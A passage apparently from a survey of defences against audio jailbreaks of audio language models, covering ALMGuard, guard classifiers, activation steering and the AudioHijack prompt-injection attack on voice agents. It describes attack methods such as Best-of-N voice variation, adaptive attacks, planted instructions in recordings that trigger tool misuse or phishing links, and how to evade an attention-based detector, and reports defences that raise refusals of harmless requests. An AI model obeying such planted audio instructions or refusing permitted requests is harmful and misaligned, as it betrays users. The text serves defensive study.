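| Smoothing | 18.4% | 36.9% | 20.5% | 34.1% | 42.8% | 17.7% | 28.4% |
| Resampling | 21.5% | 41.3% | 11.1% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 17.5% | 28.3% |
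| Written reminder | 20.6% | 36.8% | 20.9% | 28.3% | 35.9% | 9.0% | 25.3% |
| Examples of refusals | 22.3% | 27.7% | 20.2% | 24.7% | 32.4% | 2.3% | 21.6% |
| ALMGuard | 4.6% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 10.9% | 14.6% |

ALMGuard had the lowest averages against all three sound-based attacks. Against the language-based ones, two written examples of refusals worked better.

ALMGuard's advantage over random noise against AdvWave comes entirely from LLaMA-Omni, where the attack succeeded 54.8% of the time with noise and 2.9% with ALMGuard. Kang and colleagues had found that LLaMA-Omni answers 52.3% of plain harmful requests, so the noise had probably removed nearly all of the attack's added effect. ALMGuard also made the model refuse harmful requests that it would have answered without an attack. On the other three models, AdvWave succeeded 1.8% of the time on average with noise and 5.1% with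 ALMGuard. ALMGuard was clearly better than noise against the universal prefix on those models, with a success rate of 2.4% compared with 13.7%.

ALMGuard's effect on harmless use varied by model. Jin and colleagues had a language model rate answers to 800 varied audio questions from 1 to 10. Qwen2-Audio's average rating fell from 6.25 to 5.69 with ALMGuard and to a similar 5.65 with noise, but noise raised its word error rate more, to 12.14%. LLaMA-Omni's rating fell from 4.95 to 4.68 with ALMGuard. Lyra-Base, a weaker model, improved slightly in both rating and word error rate.

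Qwen2.5-Omni was the exception. Changing smaller sets of bands did not protect it well against reworded requests, so Jin and colleagues changed all 128, and the model got no benefit from band selection. Qwen2.5-Omni was the best-rated of the four models, but it also had the largest drop in rating, from 7.26 to 6.02. No other defence took its rating below 7.23.

A signal trained to produce refusals might also make a model refuse harmless requests, but Jin and colleagues don't report a refusal rate for these. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) compared ALMGuard with their own defence, which acts on the model's internal activations. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, ALMGuard raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate by 12 percentage points, from 36.8%.

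ALMGuard also failed to stop the jailbreaks in that comparison, most of which rely on wording, language or several speakers instead of optimised perturbations. The rates of unsafe answers on three collections rose from 12.6% to 13.1%, from 16.7% to 22.7% and from 42.5% to 43.6%. Liao and colleagues retrained ALMGuard on their own data and had an interest in a competing defence doing badly, so this does not overturn the original results on AdvWave. But it is consistent with those results, in which ALMGuard was least effective against persuasion.

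### An attacker who has the signal

Jin and colleagues tested the defence on LLaMA-Omni against an adaptive attacker, who had the trained signal and added it at every step while optimising AdvWave. The attack succeeded about 66% of the time, compared with 2.9% for an attacker unaware of the defence. This was 11.9 percentage points lower than with no defence. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against every baseline defence, and smoothing made it more effective than with no defence.

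Jin and colleagues call this strong robustness. It was the best result in the comparison, but two-thirds of the attacks still worked. Because the signal is fixed, an attacker can easily plan for it without expectation over transformation or the straight-through approximation. A company could keep its signal secret, which would help against outsiders. Someone with the model's weights could train a similar signal as a stand-in, although nobody has tested how well that works.

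### What the generalisation theorem covers

Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why ALMGuard should work on new attacks. Let R̂(δ) be the average loss on n training clips, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and R(δ) the expected loss on real jailbreaks. With probability at least 1 − α,

R(δ) ≤ R̂(δ) + √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

This is a standard result about averages, like the margin of error in an opinion poll. With 150 training clips and α = 0.05, the last term is √(3.69/300) = 0.11.

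The theorem assumes that the training clips are drawn independently from the same population as the jailbreaks that will be used against the model. The actual clips came from three chosen attacks on the same 50 requests, so the theorem does not cover new kinds of attack.

The theorem also requires the signal to be chosen without using the clips, but ALMGuard's signal was trained on them. Its training loss therefore probably underestimates its loss on new clips. Evaluating the signal on a separate set of clips would avoid this problem, as would a more complex bound that accounts for how many signals the training could have chosen.

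Even if the assumptions held, the bound would guarantee little. Jin and colleagues scale the loss by dividing it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 11.9 for 150,000 tokens. A margin of 0.11 then allows an average loss of 1.3 per token, or a probability of about 27% for each token of the refusal. For a ten-token sentence, the probability of the whole refusal would be about two in a million. The scaling also assumes that the loss can't exceed that logarithm, but it does whenever the model gives the right token a probability below 1 in 150,000, as may happen with the first word of a refusal when a jailbreak succeeds.

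The experiments are better evidence. ALMGuard was tested on three attacks absent from its training. It nearly eliminated the universal prefix attack, which resembles AdvWave, but had much less effect on the other two, persuasion and harmful examples.

### Whether a jailbreak sits in particular frequencies

ALMGuard selects bands for the defender's signal. The attacker's perturbation may also depend on certain bands, which a filter could remove. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, using the AdvWave-P attack on Qwen2-Audio. The attack succeeded on 76.7% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 0.8% for the same requests spoken plainly.

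They divided the perturbation into eight bands of equal width on the Mel scale, deleted one band at a time and added the rest back to the clean speech.

| Deleted band | Share of the perturbation's energy | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10.0% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 8.9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7.2% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 10.5% | 11% |
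| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 14.6% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 14.7% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24.2% | 5% |

Deleting the top band, which is the widest in hertz and contains the most energy, reduced the success rate to 5.4%. The drop may be due to the band's energy rather than to the jailbreak being concentrated there. Ranking the bands by energy alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of deletion, with a correlation of 0.95. When Chen and colleagues redrew the eight bands to contain equal energy, deleting any one of them left a success rate between 7% and 16%.

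The perturbation therefore seems to work as a whole, and losing any sizeable part breaks it. Deleting a continuous band did more damage than deleting the same energy in scattered pieces, especially at low frequencies. Among 16 bands of equal energy, deleting the narrow band between 7,520 and 7,960 Hz caused the largest drop. Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion from that result because they had no matching random deletions for comparison.

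All these tests used perturbations that had already been optimised. In a pilot with 20 requests, Chen and colleagues optimised new perturbations that could use only part of the spectrum. Attacks limited to random sets of about half the frequencies succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for attacks using the full spectrum. The success rate fell to 25% when the attack was restricted to the top band, and to 0% when it was restricted to one of the lower bands. An attacker apparently needs much of the spectrum but not any specific half, which is consistent with the failure of Dompteur's band-pass filter against informed attackers.

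Chen and colleagues removed frequencies from the perturbation only, which no real filter can do because its input mixes the perturbation with the speech. Jin and colleagues' resampling baseline is closer to a practical test because it removes everything above 7,000 Hz from the whole clip. On Qwen2-Audio, it reduced the success rate of a stronger version of AdvWave-P from 80.8% to 34.8% and raised the word error rate by only one percentage point. Resampling is an easy way to disrupt many ready-made perturbations, but about a third still work even when the attacker has not planned for it.

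Chen and colleagues also examined the bands that ALMGuard had chosen for Qwen2-Audio. When they removed about 10% of the attack's energy from those bands, its success rate was 15%. When they removed as much energy from random sets of frequencies, the success rate averaged 17% (range 15.0% to 18.7%), so the check was inconclusive. It also did not test what matters for ALMGuard, because the best bands for a signal that prompts refusal need not be those where an attack is most vulnerable.

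Attackers select bands by a similar rule. *GRM* (2026) describes a jailbreak that uses two gradients to find bands where a perturbation helps the attack but does little harm to the model's ordinary performance, which makes the attack harder to notice. In Chen and colleagues' pilot, new perturbations confined to bands chosen this way succeeded on 15 of 20 requests, no better than perturbations in random bands.

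## Classifiers that screen spoken jailbreaks, 2024–2026

ALMGuard was least effective against jailbreaks that rely on wording, where nothing in the sound is artificial. A defender can screen for these by putting a guard classifier in front of the audio language model and refusing any request that the classifier labels harmful. The guard has to identify what the speaker is asking for, whereas the MFCC classifiers of 2019 to 2022 only had to detect traces of a perturbation.

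### Repeating a request in many voices

Changing the speaker's voice once, for instance to another accent, usually does little to help a jailbreak succeed. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) put the same 246 harmful requests to 12 audio language models in several voices. The average attack success rate was 22.1% with a synthetic American voice, 22.1% with a British accent, 24.5% with an Indian accent and 21.5% with human volunteers.

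Individual models varied much more, which matters because an attacker who can try many voices needs only one that works. The British accent raised the success rate on Spirit LM from 27.2% to 39.8% but lowered it on SALMONN from 38.6% to 19.1%.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, described an attack that repeats a request with random changes until the model gives a harmful answer. They recorded people reading 159 harmful requests, varied the speed, pitch and volume, and mixed in background speech, noise and music. With up to 7,200 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 59% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% to GPT-4o's real-time voice interface and 87% to DiVA, an open model. Some of these successes come from repetition alone, because a model's answers vary at random. But after 500 tries, altered recordings succeeded about three times as often as unaltered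 ones on GPT-4o, and nearly five times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Small weaknesses become serious when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose each version of a request has an independent 3% chance of success. Over 20 tries, the attacker has a 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the chance per try to 1.5% only lowers this to 26%. To keep it below 5%, the defender has to lower the chance per try to about 0.25%.

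A denoiser could remove the noise and music that Hughes and colleagues added, but not the changes in speed and pitch. Feng and colleagues used a version of Best-of-N in which a speech synthesiser speaks the request in a different voice each time, so there is no added noise for a denoiser to remove. Any distortion the denoiser introduced would give the attacker another variant to try.

### Three guards

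The three guards in the table differ mainly in how much of a model they run. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* describes VoiceShield, a small classifier attached to Whisper's encoder. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reuses the internal vectors of the model that will answer the request. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a complete audio language model as a guard in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*.

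| Guard | Input | Training data | Output | Reported accuracy | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceShield | Audio | About 5,400 English studio clips | Safe or malicious | 99.16% on 947 clips | 0.09–0.12 s on a mid-range graphics card |
| OmniGuard | Vectors from inside the answering model | 2,800 text prompts turned into speech | Harmful or harmless | 93.09%, average of nine collections | Not measured on audio |
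| SALMONN-Guard | Audio and any typed text | 10,373 clips, 8,545 of them harmful | A label or a refusal | Missed 5% to 14% of attacks, depending on type | Not reported |

VoiceShield averages the output of Whisper's encoder over the whole clip and passes the result to a network with about 130,000 trainable weights. Its developers left Whisper's weights unchanged, so the same encoder pass can also produce a transcript. In their test, VoiceShield caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and flagged one of 647 safe ones. Four of the seven clips it missed had strong background noise.

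The safe clips in VoiceShield's test were requests such as setting a timer or asking about the weather. The malicious ones were mostly attempts to manipulate a voice agent, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions or reset a password. This made the test easier, because VoiceShield did not have to separate a dangerous question from a harmless one on the same subject.

**OmniGuard** relies on finding a layer where the model represents what someone said more than how it sounded. Verma and colleagues compared the vectors for 636 clips with those for their transcripts and scored each layer by

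U = average of cos(aᵢ, tᵢ) − average of cos(aᵢ, tⱼ) over i ≠ j,

where aᵢ is the vector for clip i, tᵢ the vector for its transcript, and cos the cosine similarity. If clips have an average similarity of 0.8 to their own transcripts and 0.3 to other transcripts, the layer scores 0.5. In LLaMA-Omni, the score was highest at layer 21 of 32, so they trained a small classifier on the vectors from that layer.

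In principle, this choice of layer should make OmniGuard less sensitive to accent, but the results don't establish that, because most of the test speech came from the same synthesiser as the training speech. The 93.09% is also less informative than it looks, because eight of the nine test collections seem to contain only harmful requests, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. On the ninth, which mixes toxic and harmless comments, accuracy was 82.03%, and Verma and colleagues don't say how many of the errors were false alarms.

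OmniGuard adds very little computation because the main model has already produced the vectors it uses. It took 0.04 seconds on a collection of text prompts, compared with 4.85 seconds for the next fastest guard. It needs access to the model's internals, so the company running a closed model could add it, but a customer couldn't.

**SALMONN-Guard** targets harm that one speaker's words may not reveal. Yang and colleagues built three kinds of test clip:

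- harmful speech that overlaps with harmless speech
- harmless speech over violent or sexual sounds
- a conversation about something harmful, with an innocent-looking typed question that refers to it

SALMONN-Guard is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on overlapping speech, clips with harmful sounds and conversations. It failed on 12.93% of the overlapping speech, 5.16% of the clips with harmful sounds and 14.08% of the conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 37.25%, 88.56% and 63.93% respectively. The paper gives SALMONN-Guard's overall failure rate as 20% in the abstract and 11.32% in the results. Weighted by the number of clips, the three rates average 9.0% for SALMONN-Guard and 73.2% for Gemini.

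These are not all jailbreak rates in the usual sense. For the first two kinds of clip, a model failed if it wrongly approved the audio, for instance as suitable for a young child. For the conversations, both harmful and confused answers counted as failures. SALMONN-Guard gave a harmful answer in 2.15% of those cases, compared with 55.12% for Gemini.

SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless clips, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. The clips were probably also easy, since none of the unguarded models misjudged more than 5% of them.

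Yang and colleagues also tested recordings with changes in pitch, speed, accent and background noise, which were absent from the guard's training. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time with SALMONN-Guard and 33% with the model it was built from. This suggests that a guard can handle altered voices, but the test used a fixed set of 18 edits per request, so it is weak evidence about how a guard would perform against an attacker who keeps trying new ones. Running a model of this size before every request also takes far more computation than running VoiceShield.

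Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The guard from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) averaged 86.0% at detecting harmful audio prompts. Qwen3-Omni, a larger general-purpose model, averaged 83.6%, so the specialised training added only a little. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes another reasoning guard, which is unrelated to Verma and colleagues' system of the same name.

### Ten models under the same attacks

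Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield on ten open audio language models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests turned into speech. They compared it with a defensive system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, including those on sensitive subjects. Each Best-of-N attack had 20 tries and counted as a success if any of them worked. The table gives average attack success rates.

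| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Literal jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request framed as a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best-of-N with new voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best-of-N with edited sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

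VoiceShield nearly eliminated literal jailbreaks, in which the speaker adds stock phrases such as an order to override earlier instructions. Its training data contained many such phrases. But it reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 7.1% to 4.4%, so it seems to detect the wording of a jailbreak better than the harm in a request. Best-of-N repeats the plain request without such wording, which probably explains much of VoiceShield's failure against it.

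Language is another likely reason. The new voices spoke ten languages, and about 86% of the clips were not in English, the only language in VoiceShield's training data. But language can't be the whole explanation, because VoiceShield also stopped few of the attacks that used edited sound, and those clips were all in English.

Harmful requests placed among harmless tasks also got past VoiceShield. It averages the encoder's output over the clip to reduce the influence of brief sounds, but this may also reduce the influence of a brief harmful request. VoiceShield also trims its input to 30 seconds, so a service would have to split longer recordings to screen them in full.

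The defensive prompt applies to anything the model understands, in any language or voice, which may be why it did so much better against Best-of-N. But on MOSS-Audio-4B, the success rate of Best-of-N with new voices rose from 12% to 22% with the prompt. That model had been the most resistant without a defence, but it had also refused 56% of harmless requests.

Best-of-N's 20 tries with new voices took about 75 seconds per request, including speech synthesis and the model's answers, while telling a story took 12 seconds. An attacker in a hurry might therefore prefer the story attack, and VoiceShield more than halved that attack's success rate. VoiceShield added 0.136 seconds to each request, but it saved time on the requests it blocked because the main model didn't have to answer them.

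### False alarms among 10,000 requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless requests and 10 Best-of-N attacks with new voices, each with up to 20 tries. Feng and colleagues' rates give these results:

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 1,710 | 3,070 | 4,610 |
| Successful attacks | 4.6 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Extra refusals per attack stopped | – | 8,000 | about 800 |

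VoiceShield causes 1,360 extra refusals and stops about 0.2 of the ten attacks, while the defensive prompt causes 2,900 extra refusals and stops 3.6. If the ten attacks were literal jailbreaks instead, VoiceShield would stop 1.7 of them, with about 800 extra refusals for each attack stopped.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary assistant. Some of the harmless requests touch on sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character uses heroin, and everyday requests would include far fewer of them. VoiceShield's developers measured one false alarm per 647 everyday commands. At that rate, the service would wrongly block only about 15 of the 10,000 requests. The number would be closer to 15 for an assistant that handles timers and weather, but might be closer to 1,360 for one that helps crime novelists write.

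The difference also determines what the service can do with an alarm. Even if VoiceShield caught all ten attacks, they would make up 40% of 25 alarms but only 0.7% of 1,370. A person could review all 25 flagged requests. With 1,370, the service could pass the flagged clips to a slower, more accurate guard such as SALMONN-Guard, a large model that would then process only about one request in seven. This would reduce false alarms but could not catch attacks that VoiceShield had missed.

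### Prompts and output filters

Peng and colleagues tested five defences on 12 models, but none of the defences screens the incoming sound. They had tried transcribing the clips for a text filter, but the transcripts of edited audio were too inaccurate. Three of the defences are system prompts from work on image models, with words such as "image" changed to "audio". The other two, the open safety classifier LLaMA-Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, filter the model's written answer.

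The next table shows average attack success rates for plain harmful requests, for Best-of-N with 600 altered versions, and for the plain requests and all eight attacks combined. The last column shows usefulness, measured as the share of 455 spoken multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly.

| Defence | Plain requests | Best-of-N | Overall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
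| None | 21.5% | 88.9% | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| LLaMA-Guard filter | 0.4% | 72.9% | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| Azure filter | 12.6% | 81.8% | 43.1% | 40.1% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 11.9% | 82.5% | 43.7% | 38.1% |
| FigStep prompt | 9.2% | 80.2% | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| AdaShield prompt | 9.4% | 60.2% | 34.1% | 34.0% |

The paper's summary table labels the Best-of-N column with another attack's name. The detailed results for undefended models show that the column is Best-of-N, and the rows with defences presumably follow the same column order.

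LLaMA-Guard stopped nearly all harmful answers to plain requests, yet Best-of-N still succeeded 72.9% of the time. An output filter checks the answer as text, so accents and background noise in the request don't reach it. But an attacker who tries 600 times also gets 600 chances to get past the filter, and needs it to miss only one harmful answer. None of these defences looks for the repetition itself, though a service could, since few ordinary users send hundreds of versions of a refused request.

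AdaShield had the lowest overall attack success rate but also reduced correct answers the most, mainly in weaker models. DiVA's score dropped from 36.0% to 9.7% and Qwen2-Audio's from 44.2% to 25.3%, while GPT-4o-Audio's dropped only from 88.6% to 84.0%. Peng and colleagues conclude that output filters are the better choice because they hardly affect usefulness. However, their questions test general knowledge, and a safety filter is unlikely to block an answer about the seasons. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the filters block harmless answers on sensitive subjects, where Feng and colleagues found many refusals.

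### Commercial models

Commercial models were also vulnerable in outside tests. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the Best-of-N attack succeeded on 65.4% of requests to GPT-4o-Audio and 97.6% of those to Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and Feng and colleagues tested only open models.

Such tests reveal little about how a company screens incoming audio. Yang and colleagues blame Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on safeguards that check text but not sound. This would explain why harmless speech over harmful sounds was so effective, but they could observe only the model's answers, and a service that screened the sound with a poor classifier might produce the same results. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter in Google's developer interface, reasoning that an attacker would do the same, so their results for Gemini measure the model's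 own refusals.

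## Detection inside the model and hidden instructions in audio, 2025–2026

A guard classifier has to infer the speaker's intent separately, although the model it protects may already encode that intent. In their work on AEGIS, Liao and colleagues probed several models layer by layer. Even when a jailbreak succeeded, they could detect the request's risk from the middle layers, but the later layers failed to turn that information into a refusal.

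A defender who runs the model can work on its activations instead of the audio. Some defences correct the activations so that the model refuses the request, while others only read them and flag suspected attacks.

### Patching the neurons that a perturbation changes

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni with projected gradient descent, using 246 harmful questions spoken in three synthetic voices. The attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni. Clean recordings and recordings with random noise never succeeded. A zero success rate looks too low for LLaMA-Omni, which answered about half of plain harmful requests in Kang and colleagues' tests, so the two teams probably counted success differently.

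Djanibekov and colleagues suspected that the perturbation works through a limited set of neurons. They measured how much each neuron's activation A changes over the L positions of a clip:

ΔA = (1/L) · Σₙ |A(xₙ + δₙ) − A(xₙ)|.

Suppose a neuron has the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 on a clean clip and 1.1, 0.3 and 0.9 on the attacked one. The absolute changes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.53. The researchers ranked the neurons by this average and altered the top 0.1% to 20% in either the audio encoder or the language model. They tried setting the selected activations to zero, adding 1 to them, and replacing them with the values from a clean clip (activation patching).

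Adding 1 to the most sensitive 0.1% of neurons in the audio encoder blocked many attacks but also raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.64% to 85.93%. The safety test searched answers for agreeable or harmful phrases, so a model that could no longer process the question could pass by producing nonsense.

Patching did much less damage. The table shows how several defences affected harmless use of Qwen2-Audio. The last column is a language model's rating of Qwen2-Audio's answers, from 1 to 10.

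| Defence | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Random noise, lowest level | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| Denoiser | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 2.86% | 6.27% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |

A real service has no clean copy of an attacked clip, so it would have to denoise the clip, run the model on the result and copy the selected activations into a run on the attacked clip. Djanibekov and colleagues estimate that this takes three times the usual inference, plus the denoising.

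The experiments patched from denoised audio to measure the effect on harmless speech, but from the true clean recording to measure protection. The reported success of up to 99% therefore depends on a recording that no defender has. Patching from denoised audio may still work well, because the denoiser alone raised the share of attacks stopped from 20.5% to 99.2%. The experiments do establish that patching disturbs ordinary use less than denoising does.

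The denoiser's success is surprising, since similar tools had barely helped against attacks on speaker recognition and on Whisper. It may have had an easier task, because it only had to disturb the perturbation enough for the model to refuse again, not restore a voice or a transcript. The attacker also had not planned for it. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that a defence that withstands a white-box attacker needs no test against weaker ones. But their attacker computed gradients only through the undefended model, and one who also computed them through the denoiser and the patch might do much better.

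### Steering towards refusal

Steering needs no second copy of the clip. The defender computes a fixed vector v for each layer in advance and adds it to the activations h of every request:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. With text models, a common way to find v is to average the activations for two groups of requests and subtract one average from the other.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with speech in *SARSteer*, but it made Qwen2-Audio answer more harmful spoken questions. The share it answered rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with a vector pointing from harmful speech to safe speech, and to 90.8% with one pointing from answered to refused questions. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the way the model represents speech. Harmful and safe questions overlap in the early layers when they arrive as text, but lie far apart in every layer when they arrive as sound, which leaves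 no usable path between them. The first vector may also have failed because moving a harmful request towards the safe ones could make the later layers treat it as safe and answer it.

SARSteer takes its direction from text instead:

1. It runs 100 harmful spoken questions through the model twice, the second time with the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." The average difference in each layer is v.
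2. It runs 100 harmless questions and finds the ten directions along which their activations vary most. It then removes the part of v that lies along those directions: v⊥ = v − UUᵀv, where the columns of U are the ten directions.
3. It adds v⊥, multiplied by α = 0.1, to every layer while the model writes its answer.

If each activation had only two numbers, v might be (3, 4). If harmless questions varied only along the first axis, v⊥ would be (0, 4), and steering would change each activation by (0, 0.4). Steering is meant to push harmful requests towards refusal without changing activations along the directions that matter for harmless ones.

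To test this, Lin and colleagues paired each harmful question with a similar harmless one, such as how to fake a bank statement and how to obtain an official one. On Qwen2-Audio, SARSteer cut the attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8%. It also raised the average of two rates, the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless questions not refused, from 70.2% to 80.0%. The gains were smaller on newer models (see the next table). AdaShield is the defensive prompt that Peng and colleagues also tested.

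| Model | Attack success: no defence | SARSteer | AdaShield | Harmless questions refused: no defence | SARSteer | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 31.2% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% | 30.0% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 54.0% |

SARSteer caused almost no extra refusals of harmless questions on these models, but Voxtral-Mini still answered nearly as many harmful ones as before. A larger α would probably increase refusals of both harmful and harmless questions.

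Lin and colleagues also tested SARSteer on perturbed audio with Qwen2-Audio. It lowered the attack success rate from 24.4% to 6.0% under a gradient-based perturbation at ε = 0.005, and from 27.2% to 7.2% under random noise. However, the same questions succeeded 51.6% of the time without any perturbation. Lin and colleagues explain that the perturbations hindered the attacker by making the speech harder to understand. The test shows that steering still works on damaged speech, but it gives little evidence about perturbations that do cause a jailbreak, like those in SPIRIT, which succeeded 79.5% of the time on the same model.

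A test with reworded requests is more convincing, because that attack succeeded on 58.0% of 50 requests to Kimi-Audio without a defence. With SARSteer, it succeeded on 10.0%. Lin and colleagues do not describe an attacker who computed gradients through the steered model.

SARSteer pushes every request towards refusal, whereas AEGIS estimates the risk from a middle layer and switches on small additional networks in the later layers only when the risk is high. Liao and colleagues report that AEGIS lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% across six models and three collections of jailbreaks, but slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

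All three defences rely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. That training may not help when the request would be harmless if it came from the user. For example, emailing someone a calendar is an ordinary task for an assistant, and is an attack only because a stranger requested it.

### Instructions planted in someone else's recording

Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack, their method of auditory prompt injection, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. In this type of attack, the attacker is a third party who controls only the recording. The victim is the user, who unknowingly delivers the attack, for example by asking an assistant to summarise a video. An agent might also fetch an attacker's clip from the web without being asked.

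The attacker needs the weights of the model or a closely related one. The method optimises the recording so that the model's reply contains text the attacker chose, such as a tool call. It trains the recording on many different user requests so that it works whatever the user asks. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, from claiming that a recording is empty to misusing tools. Average success rates on requests not used in training ranged from 79% to 96%.

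Hiding the altered segment in a long recording weakened the attack only somewhat. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, a 15-second segment succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Lengthening the segment to 30 seconds raised the success rate in the ten-minute clip to 89%.

Because the perturbations take the form of room echo, they can escape detectors that look for added noise. Attacked speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, compared with 2.23 for the better of two attacks that add noise. But Chen and colleagues had already added echo to the originals they used for comparison, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the echo itself.

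### Tests on Microsoft's and Mistral's agents

Chen and colleagues then sent attacked clips to three commercial voice agents. They made the clips using open models and, for each kind of misbehaviour, chose 50 that had already worked on those models. The rates in the table would therefore be lower for an attacker who could not test clips first.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
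|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Delivers a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a chosen persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two agents, the attackers had an open version of the same model. Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, much larger language model. Clips made for Mini still worked on Small fairly often, though exact web addresses were the hardest to transfer.

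In a reply to *IEEE Spectrum* that the news site Futurism published, Microsoft thanked the researchers, pointed out that they had tested the model directly, and said that it offers developers tools and guidance for "additional layers of protection". Mistral did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Microsoft's point is reasonable, because an application can block a tool call that the bare model would make. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test complete products and devices. In its reply, however, Microsoft leaves the defence to developers and names no protection that would recognise this attack.

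### Detectors that mostly failed

The simplest defence Chen and colleagues tried was a written warning in the prompt, with one normal and one hijacked exchange as examples. It lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour.

The model was then prompted to check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It worked better on openly malicious replies than on false claims that the recording was empty or that the model couldn't help, which look like ordinary failures.

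Two other detectors change the input and measure how far the model's output probabilities move. If p holds the probabilities before the change and q those after it, the score is

D = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), where KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Suppose the model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10. If the change moves them to 0.88 and 0.12, D is 0.004. If it moves them to 0.60 and 0.40, D is 0.54.

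One detector hid some of the audio tokens from the model. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.85, and it did best when it hid only a small share of the tokens. Its equal error rate was 21% to 36%, so even the best setting would wrongly flag about one normal recording in five.

The other applied WaveGuard's transformations to the sound. WaveGuard normally compares transcripts, but an open-ended reply has no single correct wording, so Chen and colleagues used D instead. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding. They suggest that these operations leave the echo-like perturbation largely intact, and that the probabilities are too unstable to use as a signal. The test left out Mel inversion, the transformation WaveGuard's developers preferred. Mel inversion might have done better, although a Mel spectrogram also preserves much of a room's echo.

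### Measuring what the model attends to

The most successful detector used the model's attention weights. When a language model writes a word, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier material, and the weights show how much the head draws on each part. Chen and colleagues computed

D = W(recording) − W(user's request)

for every head in every layer. If a head gives 0.3 of its weight to the recording and 0.5 to the request, its entry is −0.2. If an attack shifts those weights to 0.7 and 0.2, the entry becomes 0.5. The researchers compressed the resulting list of numbers and trained a linear classifier to separate attacked recordings from normal ones.

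The classifier flagged 93% of the attacks (a recall of 0.93), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks (a precision of 0.98).

This detector works because AudioHijack overrides the user by explicitly training the recording to draw more of the model's attention than the user's request does. An attacker who knows about the detector can train the recording to draw less attention. When Chen and colleagues did this, the detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. The attack succeeded less often because the user's request kept more influence over the reply.

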